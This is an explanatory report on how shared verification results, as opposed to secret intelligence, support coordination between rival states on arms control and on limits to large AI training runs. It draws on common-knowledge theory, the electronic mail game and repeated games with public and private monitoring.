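# Shared verification results and intelligence reports: how information parity supports international coordination

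## What separates a shared verification result from an intelligence report

Governments that agree to limit something, such as nuclear missiles or the training of very large AI systems, need to know whether the other parties are keeping to the limit. To find out, each government can gather its own intelligence and keep most of it secret, or the parties can agree in advance on how to collect and check evidence and then all receive the result. A familiar argument in arms control, and now in proposals for governing advanced AI, is that rivals can build cooperation on a finding they all hold, but not on one state's secret report.

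Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to a cap of 100 missile launchers each. Both do better if both comply than if both exceed the cap, but each does worst if it complies while the other secretly builds more. So each must keep judging whether the other is complying. A's satellites then photograph what look like 110 launchers in B, and A's government concludes that B is cheating. B doesn't know what A has seen, so it doesn't know to explain that twelve of the objects are training dummies. A could show B the photographs, but B would then learn how sharp A's cameras are.

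Suppose instead that A and B had set up a joint inspection team. The team visits B's bases, counts 98 launchers and 12 dummies, and gives both governments the same signed count. B's forces are the same as in the first case, where A starts building more launchers, but this time A probably does not.

### Monitoring, verification and intelligence

Monitoring collects data on an activity, and verification uses that data to judge whether a party is keeping its commitment. Governments broadly accept this usage. In the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a panel that included American, Russian and Chinese officials agreed to define verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research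 centre VERTIC, has almost the same wording.

Neither definition specifies who does the judging. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), written for the US Congress, describes verification as something one country does to another and divides it into five parts. Treaty language defines what counts as a launcher. Monitoring collects counts and images. Analysis sorts them and compares sources. Evaluation determines whether the evidence amounts to a violation, and resolution is deciding how to respond. Woolf calls evaluation more a political step than a technical one, because the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt and political leaders have to decide how much they can accept.

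To monitor one another, states rely heavily on national technical means: their own satellites, radars and electronic listening systems, which work without the other side's help. The phrase entered arms control with a US–Soviet treaty of 1972. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes these means as derived from intelligence activities, and Woolf notes that the United States and Russia would run the systems even without a treaty to verify. The same photograph can therefore serve both intelligence and verification. *Verification*, a 1980s book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines intelligence as all the ways one state learns about another, verification as the lawful part that serves to demonstrate compliance with a treaty, and espionage as the unlawful part. The book adds that these distinctions blur in practice,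 since a device that monitors a treaty almost always picks up other information as well.

Shared verification results and intelligence reports differ in who agreed to the procedure and who receives the finding. The choice of instrument does not distinguish them. One state produces an intelligence report for itself, from sources it controls and usually keeps secret. A shared verification result is a finding about compliance that comes out of an agreed procedure and goes to all parties. Satellite photographs taken under a treaty have features of both. The treaty may forbid state B to interfere with state A's satellite, but the pictures still go only to A, so what A concludes from them is an intelligence report.

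| | Intelligence report | Shared verification result |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the evidence | One state, with its own satellites, agents and listening posts | Inspectors, instruments or a joint body, under rules that all parties accepted |
| Who receives the finding | That state's leaders, and any ally they choose to tell | Every party |
| Who can check it | Only people with access to the secret sources | Any party, by examining the data or at least the procedure |
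| Whether the accused state sees the evidence | Usually not | Yes, and it can answer |
| Whether each party knows what the others know | No; each has to guess | Yes; each knows that the others received the same finding |

The row about the accused state matters for accuracy as well as fairness. Every monitoring system produces false alarms, which SIPRI defines as events that look like a violation but have an innocent or irrelevant source. A state can reduce false alarms by making its system less sensitive, but then it misses more real violations. Asking the suspected state for an explanation avoids this trade-off, and SIPRI calls it an excellent method that states use too rarely. In a joint inspection, the team can ask B's officers on the spot, because they are standing next to the dummies when the team counts them. A government holding a secret report must first consider what asking would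 reveal.

A notification, which is a state's unchecked statement about itself, is neither a shared verification result nor an intelligence report. It reaches everyone, as a shared result does, but if A doubts B's honesty, A has little reason to believe B's own count. Treaties often start with such declarations, which inspectors then check.

### Information parity and its three levels

Information parity is a condition in which all parties to an arrangement hold the same relevant findings, can check them, and know that the others hold them too. This report uses the phrase for convenience. It is not a standard term, and it differs from the older use of "parity" to mean a rough equality of arsenals. The nearest established term is transparency, which UNIDIR and VERTIC explain as openness, meaning that information is freely available to all parties, "whether raw, processed or analyzed". Open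 information can still leave the parties unequal, because one of them may lack the means to interpret it. Parity can usefully be split into three levels.

1. Equal access to raw data. Both governments receive every photograph and measurement that the inspectors took.
2. Equal ability to analyse it. Both also have the specialists, software and experience to redo the count and find a mistake in it.
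3. Equal access to conclusions only. Both receive the same answer, such as "B is below the cap", and neither receives B's underlying data from the inspectors.

Access to raw data is the easiest of these to write into a treaty, but it can be of little use alone. SIPRI gives the example of a seismograph trace, which only a trained seismologist can interpret, using rules that took the discipline many years to develop. The ability to analyse data depends on money and training, which states have in very unequal amounts, and collecting the data also takes money. According to SIPRI, many states were unhappy that those able to afford advanced national technical means used them unilaterally, and would have preferred an international approach.

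Sharing only the conclusions protects secrets best. Mayhew and colleagues describe one design for checking nuclear warheads in which a device compares the radiation from a warhead with readings from a master copy and shows "match" or "no match". An information barrier, a filter built into the equipment, keeps the readings from the inspectors. No treaty has yet used such a system. Because the inspecting state cannot check the data, it has to satisfy itself that nobody has rigged the device, so it matters who built it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals who develop verification tools together would trust the results more, though the joint work could expose details of their hardware.

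When less data is shared, states have to trust the procedure more, so the claim that two states "have the same information" means little without knowing how much of the data is shared. Parity also applies only to the findings that the arrangement covers. If state A has better satellites than state B, A will still know things that B does not, whatever the inspectors give them.

### What inspectors and intelligence agencies each do well

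*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) compares national intelligence agencies with international verification organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. It finds that each is strong where the other is weak, so the table is not a ranking. States admit inspectors from the international bodies because they regard those bodies as legitimate. Once on site, the inspectors can verify declared activities and confirm or disprove an allegation of secret cheating. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of hidden activity, which can give inspectors a place to start.

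The history of nuclear inspection supports Acton's point. Mayhew and colleagues note that until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated in practice on declared material in declared facilities. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 showed how much that approach could miss. The same problem can arise in the two-state case. If B hides thirty launchers in a forest that its declaration leaves out, the joint team can count 98 at the declared bases and mislead both governments by honestly reporting that number. A's secret sources might be the only ones to notice the hidden launchers.

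Acton concludes that effective verification needs intelligence agencies to pass their leads to inspectors, which is risky for both. Shared results therefore cannot simply replace intelligence. In the defensible version of the parity argument, intelligence is used to raise suspicions, and the shared procedure is used to settle them in a form that all parties can accept. Even that depends on the parties continuing to trust the inspectors. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a possible joint panel on AI monitoring could not give the parties shared assurance if they did not trust the panel or its custody of their information.

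### The same cap, applied to AI

Compute means the chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the calculations done on those chips. A training run is the long calculation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running nonstop for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A FLOP threshold is a stated total above which a rule applies, whether a ban or a duty to report.

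Such a threshold gives A and B something to count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that large-scale AI development needs physical clusters of chips, which outsiders can detect and measure far more easily than data or algorithms, and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Daley works through a version of the two-state case in which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips. A technical secretariat that they govern jointly compares records of chip use with chip inventories, which would produce shared verification results.

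*The Closing Window* (2026) more modestly recommends that the two countries tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become, partly to prepare diplomatically for later verification. Such exchanges would be notifications rather than shared verification results until somebody checked the information.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for information parity has five premises. Its conclusion is that rivals who want to limit an activity can do so using shared verification results in cases where secret intelligence would not be enough.

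1. Coordination needs common knowledge: everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A holds back because it expects B to hold back, and B's choice depends in turn on what it expects of A. The next section, on common knowledge, asks whether states really need this much or can manage with less.

2. Secret information cannot supply common knowledge. B cannot rely on A's knowing something if B has never seen A's report, and it has reason to suspect a rival that publishes only what suits it. There is an awkward case on the other side, however. The 1972 US–Soviet limits on missile launchers and missile defences had no verification beyond each side's own national technical means, according to Mayhew and colleagues, although the two governments did set up a channel for raising questions about compliance. The sections on public and private monitoring and on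 credibility take up this premise.

3. Agreed verification can supply it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states the claim for AI, holding that verification makes meaningful coordination possible even between countries that deeply distrust each other. It also assumes a world in which the major powers already have substantial political will to coordinate. The sections on arms-control treaties and on economic regimes compare the premise with the record, and the two sections on AI ask what governments can learn today and what they could verify.

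4. The cost in secrets is bearable. Access that proves compliance can also reveal what an adversary could exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. A visit to count B's launchers also shows A where to aim. The section on secrets on both sides examines the price, and the section on verifying compute and training asks whether technical safeguards could lower it for AI.

5. Shared findings lead to action. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that verification is no substitute for measures to enforce a treaty. Woolf recalls that many American analysts of the 1970s and 1980s expected Washington to do nothing even if it caught the Soviet Union cheating, for want of military means or political will. The section on cases in which shared results do not settle the matter tests this premise.

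The argument depends on some premises more than others. If secret information turns out to support some coordination, premise 2 fails, but shared results could still be a better basis than secret reports. It would be more serious if premise 4 failed, because states would then refuse the inspections. If premise 5 fails, A and B can have the same well-checked findings and still keep building launchers. The argument also applies only to states that already see some benefit in mutual limits or warning. Daley says explicitly that verification cannot create that interest where it is missing, and adds that a state expecting a lasting lead in AI may have no reason to accept monitoring.

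## Common knowledge: why it matters that others know what you know

The first premise of the parity argument is that coordination needs common knowledge, a concept from philosophy and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Strictly, the premise is too strong, because states can coordinate with less than common knowledge. But collecting more secret information, or sending confirmations back and forth, may not give them even that.

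### Private, mutual and common knowledge

In the example of the two rivals, suppose that the cap is 100 launchers and state B has 98. At first only B knows this, which makes it private knowledge. Then A secretly counts the launchers by satellite and correctly concludes that B is complying. Both states now know the fact, which makes it mutual knowledge. But B doesn't know that A knows, so B may fear that A still suspects cheating and is about to build more launchers, and may build first. If a spy tells B about A's count, B can relax, but A doesn't know about the spy and may still think that B is nervous.

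Each secret discovery settles one question about who knows what but leaves the next one open. A joint inspection team can settle all of them at once by reading the count aloud to both delegations. The count then becomes common knowledge because A hears it, B sees A hear it, A sees that B has noticed, and so on.

No government can think through an endless series of such steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of the idea in 1969 and showed that a few conditions are enough to imply the whole series. In the launcher example, the conditions are that both delegations hear the announcement, and that each can infer from it both that the other has heard it and that B is below the cap. Lewis also assumed that the parties know they reason alike from the same background information,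 which is a demanding assumption for rivals. If the team read out raw sensor data, and B doubted that A had anyone able to interpret them, B's compliance would not be common knowledge even though the data were.

Economists generally use Robert Aumann's 1976 definition of common knowledge, which is based on sets of possible situations. The test starts with a list containing the actual situation and every situation that either state cannot rule out. For each situation on the list, one adds any others that either state could not rule out if that situation were real, and repeats this until the list stops growing. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation on the list. In the actual situation, B complies and A has secretly counted the launchers, so both states know that B complies. But B cannot rule out that A has not counted them, and if A had not, A could not rule out that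 B was cheating. The list therefore includes a situation in which B cheats, so B's compliance is not common knowledge.

An announcement can change behaviour even when everyone already knows what it says. In a puzzle described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but their own. Suppose two are messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Both messy diners already knew that at least one person was messy, since each can see the other. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that the other would have wiped at once if everyone else's face were clean, so their own face must be messy too. At the second ring, both wipe. Without the announcement, neither could have learned anything from the other's hesitation.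 A joint inspection result might likewise matter to two governments even if their intelligence agencies both knew the result beforehand.

### A stag hunt with launchers

The rivals' choice resembles what game theorists call a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Here, "restrain" means keeping to the cap and "race" means building beyond it. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

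| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing gives A a payoff of 3 whatever B does. Restraint gives A 4 if B restrains and 0 if B races. If A thinks B will restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 4q on average, which is better than racing only when q is above 3/4. If A put the chance of B's restraint at 70 per cent, it would expect 2.8 from restraint and 3 from racing, so it would race even though it preferred joint restraint and thought B would probably restrain.

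B makes the same calculation about A, so what A should expect of B depends on what A thinks B expects of A. By secretly counting B's launchers, A learns how many B has built so far, but little about whether B feels safe enough to stop there.

Common knowledge does not guarantee a good outcome in this game. If each state expects the other to race, racing is the best reply for both, however well they know the launcher counts. A shared result makes joint restraint possible, but the states still have to settle on it. The payoffs also assume that a state gains nothing extra by racing when its rival shows restraint. If the payoff for doing so were 5 instead of 3, each state would race regardless of what it expected the other to do, unless something else deterred it, such as the prospect of punishment in later rounds.

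### The electronic mail game

Private messages between two governments can fail badly to create common knowledge, even if each government confirms what it has received. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) demonstrates this problem. The version below uses payoffs like those in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996).

Suppose that restraint makes sense for A and B only if a third state, C, is not arming. The chance that C is not arming is 0.3, and only A can find out. A state that races gets 0. A state that restrains gains 1 if the other also restrains and C is not arming, and loses 2 otherwise. If a state thinks the probability of gaining 1 is q, its expected payoff from restraint is q − 2(1 − q), so restraint is worth the risk only if q exceeds 2/3.

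When A learns that C is not arming, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each government can see only what its own computer has sent and received.

1. If A learns that C is arming, A races.
2. Suppose that B has received nothing. Either C is arming, which had a probability of 0.7, or C is not arming and the first message got lost, which had a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. B therefore puts 0.7/0.73, or about 0.96, on C's arming, and races.
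3. Suppose that A has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost (0.1), or it arrived and B's reply got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). A therefore puts 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, on its own message having been lost. In that case B has received nothing and will race. The chance that B restrains is at most 0.47, well short of 2/3, so A races despite knowing that C is not arming.
4. Suppose that B has received one message and has heard nothing since confirming it. By the same sum, B puts 0.53 on the confirmation having been lost, in which case A is in the position of step 3 and races. So B races too, although both governments now know that C is not arming.

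The same calculation applies after every further message. Whoever sent the last unanswered message thinks it probably never arrived, in which case the other government is still at the previous step, where it races. When C is not arming, ten successive messages all get through about 35 per cent of the time, and even then both states race. More reliable equipment doesn't help, because even if only one message in a thousand got lost, the sender of an unanswered message would still think the probability that it was lost was slightly more than one half.

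It works better if A sends one message and asks for no reply. A then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the message arriving and expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from restraint, which is better than racing. If B receives the message, it knows that A sent it and can restrain as well. Confirmations do harm because when A expects a reply and none comes, its confidence that the message arrived falls from 0.9 to 0.47.

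A neutral party can also deliver the news. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players on equal terms, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs at stake. With the numbers used here, and an independent 0.1 chance of losing each message, a state that hears from the mediator assigns a 0.9 probability to the other having heard too, which is high enough for it to choose restraint.

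| How the news that C is not arming travels | Highest share of such cases in which both can restrain |
|---|---|
| Messages with endless confirmations | 0% |
| A mediator sends one message to each state | 81% |
| A sends B one message and expects no reply | 90% |
| Someone announces it to both in the same room | 100% |

The mediator ranks below the single message because two messages have to arrive instead of one. The table does not show the mediator's advantage, which is that B does not have to take A's word for the news. Whether B would believe A is a separate problem.

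With more states, the pattern of communication also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which people decide whether to join a revolt. To apply it to states, suppose that each of four states is willing to show restraint if at least three of them do, and that each knows only its own willingness and that of the states it talks to. If they talk in a ring, state 1 hears from states 2 and 4, so it knows that three states, including itself, are willing. But state 2 does not hear from state 4. As far as state 1 knows, state 3 might be unwilling, in which case state 2 would know of only one willing partner and would not take the risk. Every state reasons this way, so none shows restraint. If instead states 1, 2 and 3 all talk to one another and state 4 talks only to state 3, there are still four channels, but the first three states have common knowledge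 that they are willing and can show restraint together.

Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, similarly finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet together. A series of bilateral briefings is therefore a poor substitute for one report to all parties.

### How close to common knowledge is close enough

In the e-mail game, A never learns whether the single message arrived, so the message creates common p-belief rather than common knowledge, and that is enough for it to work. For a fact to be common p-belief, each player must give it a probability of p or more, each must be at least that confident that all the players do so, and the same must hold at every further level. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced this as a substitute for common knowledge. If players with a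 limited number of options could coordinate under common knowledge, and each would then strictly lose by deviating, they can also coordinate under common p-belief for some p below 1.

In the e-mail game, the necessary p is 2/3. The single message, once it arrives, makes C's restraint common 0.9-belief. Morris and Shin show that with endless confirmations, C's restraint never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, however many messages get through. The first premise of the parity argument should therefore say that states need fairly high confidence, though not certainty, at every level of "they know that we know". A long chain of private confirmations can fail to provide that confidence.

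States whose interests are closer need less common knowledge to cooperate. In the e-mail game, a state that races loses nothing when its rival restrains alone. Suppose it also lost 2, as an ally might. Restraint would then be worthwhile whenever the rival's probability of restraining was above 2/5. After sending one message and getting no reply, A puts the probability that the message arrived at 0.47, so A would restrain and the chain of reasoning would break at step 3. Morris and Shin trace the failure to cooperate to this conflict of interest combined with each side's inability to commit itself in advance, both of which are normal between military rivals.

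Some philosophers doubt that real people reason as the game requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Harvey Lederman's argument that the paradox depends on players having common knowledge of each other's rationality, which real people lack. If one player thinks it likely enough that the other would take the risk regardless, the two can coordinate after a few messages. Lederman also argues that people never have strict common knowledge of anything, because nobody knows exactly how a shared event looked to anyone else. Other philosophers dispute this. If Lederman is right, even a count that inspectors read aloud to both delegations falls short of common knowledge, and the strict form of the premise implies that coordination is impossible. People clearly do coordinate, which is another reason to prefer the weaker form.

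Near-common knowledge has a limit that matters for the design of agreements. Morris and Shin imagine two friends who meet every week on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. Both would be better off at the bar on dry days and at the restaurant on wet ones, but each chooses a spot to be close to the other. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right 95 per cent of the time. On a dry day, the first friend stops a little short of the bar in case the other's forecast is wrong. The second expects this and makes a similar adjustment. Each round of this reasoning brings the dry-day spot and the wet-day spot a tenth closer together, until the friends choose the same spot whatever the weather and ignore what they know. Any small chance of error in the forecast has this effect, because the friends can stop anywhere along the street. By analogy,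 near-common knowledge may support a fixed cap of 100 launchers better than a promise to adjust forces continuously to the level of threat.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory evidence suggests that public information helps, though perhaps less than the theory implies. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) had groups play a coordination game modelled on a speculative attack on a currency, in which the risky choice pays only if enough others make it too. In some sessions all players had the same information about the payoffs, and in others each player had a private signal. Theory predicts several possible outcomes in the first case and a single one in the second, if the private signals are precise enough.

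In experiments by Heinemann and colleagues, players took the risk once their information passed some threshold, whether they had common information or private signals. With common information, the thresholds moved from the single predicted outcome towards the one that pays everybody most, while with private signals they stayed nearer the prediction. The direction of this difference favours the parity argument, but the differences in behaviour were small, and the researchers could predict where groups would coordinate about equally well in both cases. One possible reason is that each private signal was also a rough guide to what the other players had seen. A government often has no such guide to a rival's secret intelligence.

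Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested the effect of different levels of knowledge more directly, using a choice much like the stag hunt. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit, or try to work with a partner for a larger one that they received only if the partner made the same choice. More of them tried to work together when the payoffs were common knowledge than when they had only private or shared knowledge. Neither experiment shows how governments behave when a mistake could lose them a war, but together they suggest that people respond to what others know, even without being taught the theory.

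### When the shared finding is wrong

The same property that makes a public finding useful for coordination also makes its errors more damaging. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large group of people who each want to match an unknown number and also to stay close to what the others do. Picture many states deciding how to respond to B's arsenal, each with its own estimate of B's total and all with the same published estimate. Let α be the precision of the public estimate and β that of each private one, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the importance of staying close to the others. Each state then gives the public estimate a weight of

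α / (α + (1 − r)β).

If the two kinds of estimate are equally precise, states that care only about the truth (r = 0) give the public estimate half the weight, and states that care equally about the truth and staying close to the others (r = 1/2) give it two thirds. Suppose B has 128 launchers, thirty of them hidden in a forest, and inspectors publish a count of 98. If the private estimates average 128, states that care only about the truth act on average as if B had 113. With r at one half, they act as if B had 108. This makes sense because each state knows that the others will also rely on the published figure. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find the same heightened response to public information in a wider class of games in which players want to act alike.

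In Morris and Shin's model, a slightly more precise public estimate can reduce welfare only if private estimates are more than eight times as precise as the public one. Morris and Shin measure welfare by how close people's actions come to the truth. From the weights above, the average squared error is (α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)². A slight increase in public precision makes this error larger only if α is less than (1 − r)(2r − 1)β, and (1 − r)(2r − 1) is at most 1/8, at r = 3/4. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, therefore argued that the model favours transparency except in very special circumstances. The case for shared findings is stronger in a stag hunt, because both states gain from coordinating, whereas Morris and Shin treat the effort to stay close to others as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss.

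The special circumstances are plausible in arms control, however, because one well-placed agent may know far more about the hidden launchers than inspectors who visit only the declared bases. If the inspectors report that B is complying, other states may discount a much better private source because they expect everyone else to follow the report. They would have less reason to discount that source if the inspectors reported "98 launchers at the declared bases" instead of concluding that B is below the cap.

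## Public and private monitoring: how cooperation is kept up over time

Governments decide every year whether to keep to a launcher cap, and what they learn about this year's conduct affects what they do next year. This repetition lets each state deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating, which it could not do in a one-off game. Whether the threat works depends partly on who sees the evidence. Under public monitoring, all states see the same signal of past conduct, even if that signal is sometimes wrong. Under private monitoring, each state sees only its own signal, as when a government relies on secret intelligence.

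Simple threats work under public monitoring but not under private monitoring. This seems to support the second premise of the parity argument, although theorists have found several ways to make threats work under private monitoring too. In the laboratory experiment reported in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), people kept up cooperation under both kinds of monitoring.

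### When each state sees what the other did

Suppose the two rivals now face these payoffs every year, with A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in the stag hunt, a state gains by racing even when it is sure its rival will show restraint. Racing earns a state 1 more in the current year whatever the rival does, so both would race if the game were played only once.

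In a repeated game, the states also care about later years. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, and the same payoff a year later is worth 0.9², or 0.81. Permanent joint restraint, with a payoff of 2 each year, is therefore worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ).

Suppose that both states follow a rule called grim trigger: restrain until somebody races, then race for ever. If both can see exactly what the other did, a state that cheats gets 3 this year and 0 in every later year. Restraint is at least as good if

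2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Cooperation also requires only modest patience if cheating is detected within a year. If detection took five years, the relevant discount factor would be δ⁵, and a state with an annual δ of 0.8 would narrowly fail the test, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.328.

### A public signal that is sometimes wrong

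Now suppose that neither state can see the other's conduct directly. Each year, a joint inspection team gives both governments the same verdict, either "alarm" or "all clear". The team raises the alarm 80 per cent of the time if one state cheats, and 5 per cent of the time if both comply. Both states hold back until the first alarm, then race for ever.

Let V be the value of this arrangement to each state while cooperation lasts. If both comply, each gets 2 this year, and cooperation survives into the next year with probability 0.95:

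V = 2 + 0.95δV, so V = 2/(1 − 0.95δ).

A state that cheats for one year gets 3, and cooperation survives with probability 0.2. Complying is at least as good if V ≥ 3 + 0.2δV. Putting in the value of V gives

2(1 − 0.2δ) ≥ 3(1 − 0.95δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.45, or about 0.41.

The errors raise the necessary patience only from 0.33 to 0.41, but they also make restraint less valuable. At a discount factor of 0.9, V is 2/0.145, or about 13.8, compared with 20 if there were no false alarms. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every alarm is false, and both governments know it. They still have to act on alarms, because otherwise either could cheat without being punished. They have only about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a false alarm.

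Milder punishment recovers most of the loss. Suppose both states respond to an alarm by racing for one year and then returning to restraint. At a discount factor of 0.9, the arrangement is worth about 19.1. Cheating once would yield 3 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) × 19.1, or about 18.8, which is still less than restraint yields. But this depends on both states starting and ending the punishment in the same year, which they can do because they receive the same verdict.

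Making inspection results public can't make up for very poor inspections. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive a limit on how strongly any repeated game can discourage cheating, given the players' patience and the precision of their monitoring. The limit applies whether monitoring is public or private.

### Why the same threat fails with private signals

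If there is no joint team, each state relies on its own intelligence service to watch the other, with the same 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat and the same 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The two services make errors independently and keep their findings secret. Each state plans to show restraint until its own service raises an alarm, and then to race for ever.

Suppose that A's service raises an alarm at the end of the first year. A expected B to comply, because B's plan was to start with restraint. A therefore takes the alarm for a mistake. It also knows that B's service has probably seen nothing wrong, so there is a 95 per cent chance that B will restrain again next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, A can compare two options:

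1. Race for ever, as planned. A gets 3 a year until B's service notices, which it does with probability 0.8 each year. If B is still restraining, this is worth 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2), or about 3.7. Allowing for the 5 per cent chance that B has already had a false alarm of its own, it is worth about 3.5.
2. Ignore the alarm, and all later ones. If B is still restraining, this is worth about 10.7, even though B may one day have a false alarm and start racing. If B has already switched to racing, A loses 1 a year for ever, which is worth −10. On average, the option is worth 0.95 × 10.7 − 0.05 × 10, or about 9.7.

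A does much better by ignoring the alarm. B can work this out too, and if A is going to ignore alarms, B can cheat without fear of punishment, so the plan fails.

Whether the alarm comes from the joint team or is secret, A is sure that B complied and that the alarm is false. With the joint team, A knows that B received the same alarm and is about to race, so A's best reply is to race too. If the alarm is secret, A expects B to keep showing restraint, so punishing B would only start a conflict.

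Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, tell the same story about two traders who ship each other fruit that sometimes spoils on the way. A trader who is certain that his partner sent good fruit will blame the journey for every bad crate. Better packing would not solve this unless it prevented spoilage entirely.

### Building doubt into the strategies

A state has reason to act on an alarm only if it already had some doubt about its rival. One solution is to create that doubt deliberately by having each state play what game theorists call a mixed strategy, choosing at random at the start between grim trigger and racing for ever. Its rival knows the odds but not which one it chose.

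With the numbers above and a discount factor of 0.45, each state has to choose grim trigger with a probability of about 0.88, which leaves the other indifferent between the two plans. A then starts out thinking that B is racing with probability 0.12. After an alarm, that rises to

(0.12 × 0.8) / (0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.05), or about 0.69,

and A now prefers to race. The punishment has become credible, but only because each state really does cheat from the start about one time in eight.

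Patience usually helps cooperation, but here it is an obstacle. At a discount factor of 0.9, A has so much future cooperation to lose that it would give B another chance even if it thought B was probably racing. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in a working version of their paper, describe a way around this. The players split the relationship into several separate games and play each one only once every several rounds, which lowers the discount factor within each game. In the example, seven games would be enough, since they would lower it to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. But A would then not respond to an alarm from year 1 until year 8, and it is hard to imagine a government waiting seven years to respond when it suspects its rival of cheating.

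Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, proved that players can come close to full cooperation under private monitoring. The proof assumes that signals are rarely wrong, that players are patient and that the payoffs meet a further condition. Obara (1999) showed that two players can do this without the payoff condition if their monitoring is almost perfect and equally accurate for both, though only for some range of discount factors.

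The result is less encouraging when the game has a known end. In the published version of the fruit-trading paper, Bhaskar and van Damme (2002) found that mixed strategies then support only partial cooperation, even if monitoring is almost perfect. To get close to full cooperation, the traders also need a "sunspot" at the end of each period, which is a random event that both can see and that is unrelated to their conduct, such as a public coin toss. Seeing the same event lets them forgive at the same time, so a shared fact can help even if it contains no information about compliance.

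### Telling each other what they saw

The states could also announce their alarms. An announcement is public, so both can respond to it together. Kandori and Matsushima, in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998), and Olivier Compte, in a separate paper that year, proved folk theorems for private monitoring with communication. A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone, including full cooperation.

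Aoyagi (2005) points out that these models assume all players report publicly and at the same time, so no player can hear another's report before deciding what to say. Compte's technique also required the players' signals to be independent. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, extended it to correlated signals.

Getting the players to report truthfully is the hard part. If announcing an alarm leads both states to race, the state that announces it also punishes itself, so a state that believes the alarm is false would rather keep quiet. Bhaskar and van Damme show that complaining by telephone fails for this reason when the fruit traders deal with each other only a fixed number of times.

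An agreement can remove the motive for silence by ensuring that a report does not affect the reporter's own payoff. Suppose that after A reports an alarm, a public lottery decides what happens for one year. With probability 2/3, A races while B restrains, and otherwise both race. A then expects 2/3 × 3 = 2, the same as under joint restraint, so it gains nothing by hiding an alarm or inventing one. B expects −2/3 instead of 2, which is enough to deter cheating. Rival states would find this difficult to arrange, because B has to accept the penalty and A has to be able to tell whether B has served it.

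### Nearly the same report

Monitoring can fall between fully public and fully private. For example, two governments might receive the same inspection report but occasionally read it differently, or photograph the same site from different satellites. Mailath and Morris (2002), in *Repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, found that grim trigger often fails in such cases, even when the private signals are arbitrarily close to a public one. Under grim trigger, a single alarm many years ago can determine what a state does today. If one government saw that alarm and the other missed it, their actions can remain uncoordinated indefinitely.

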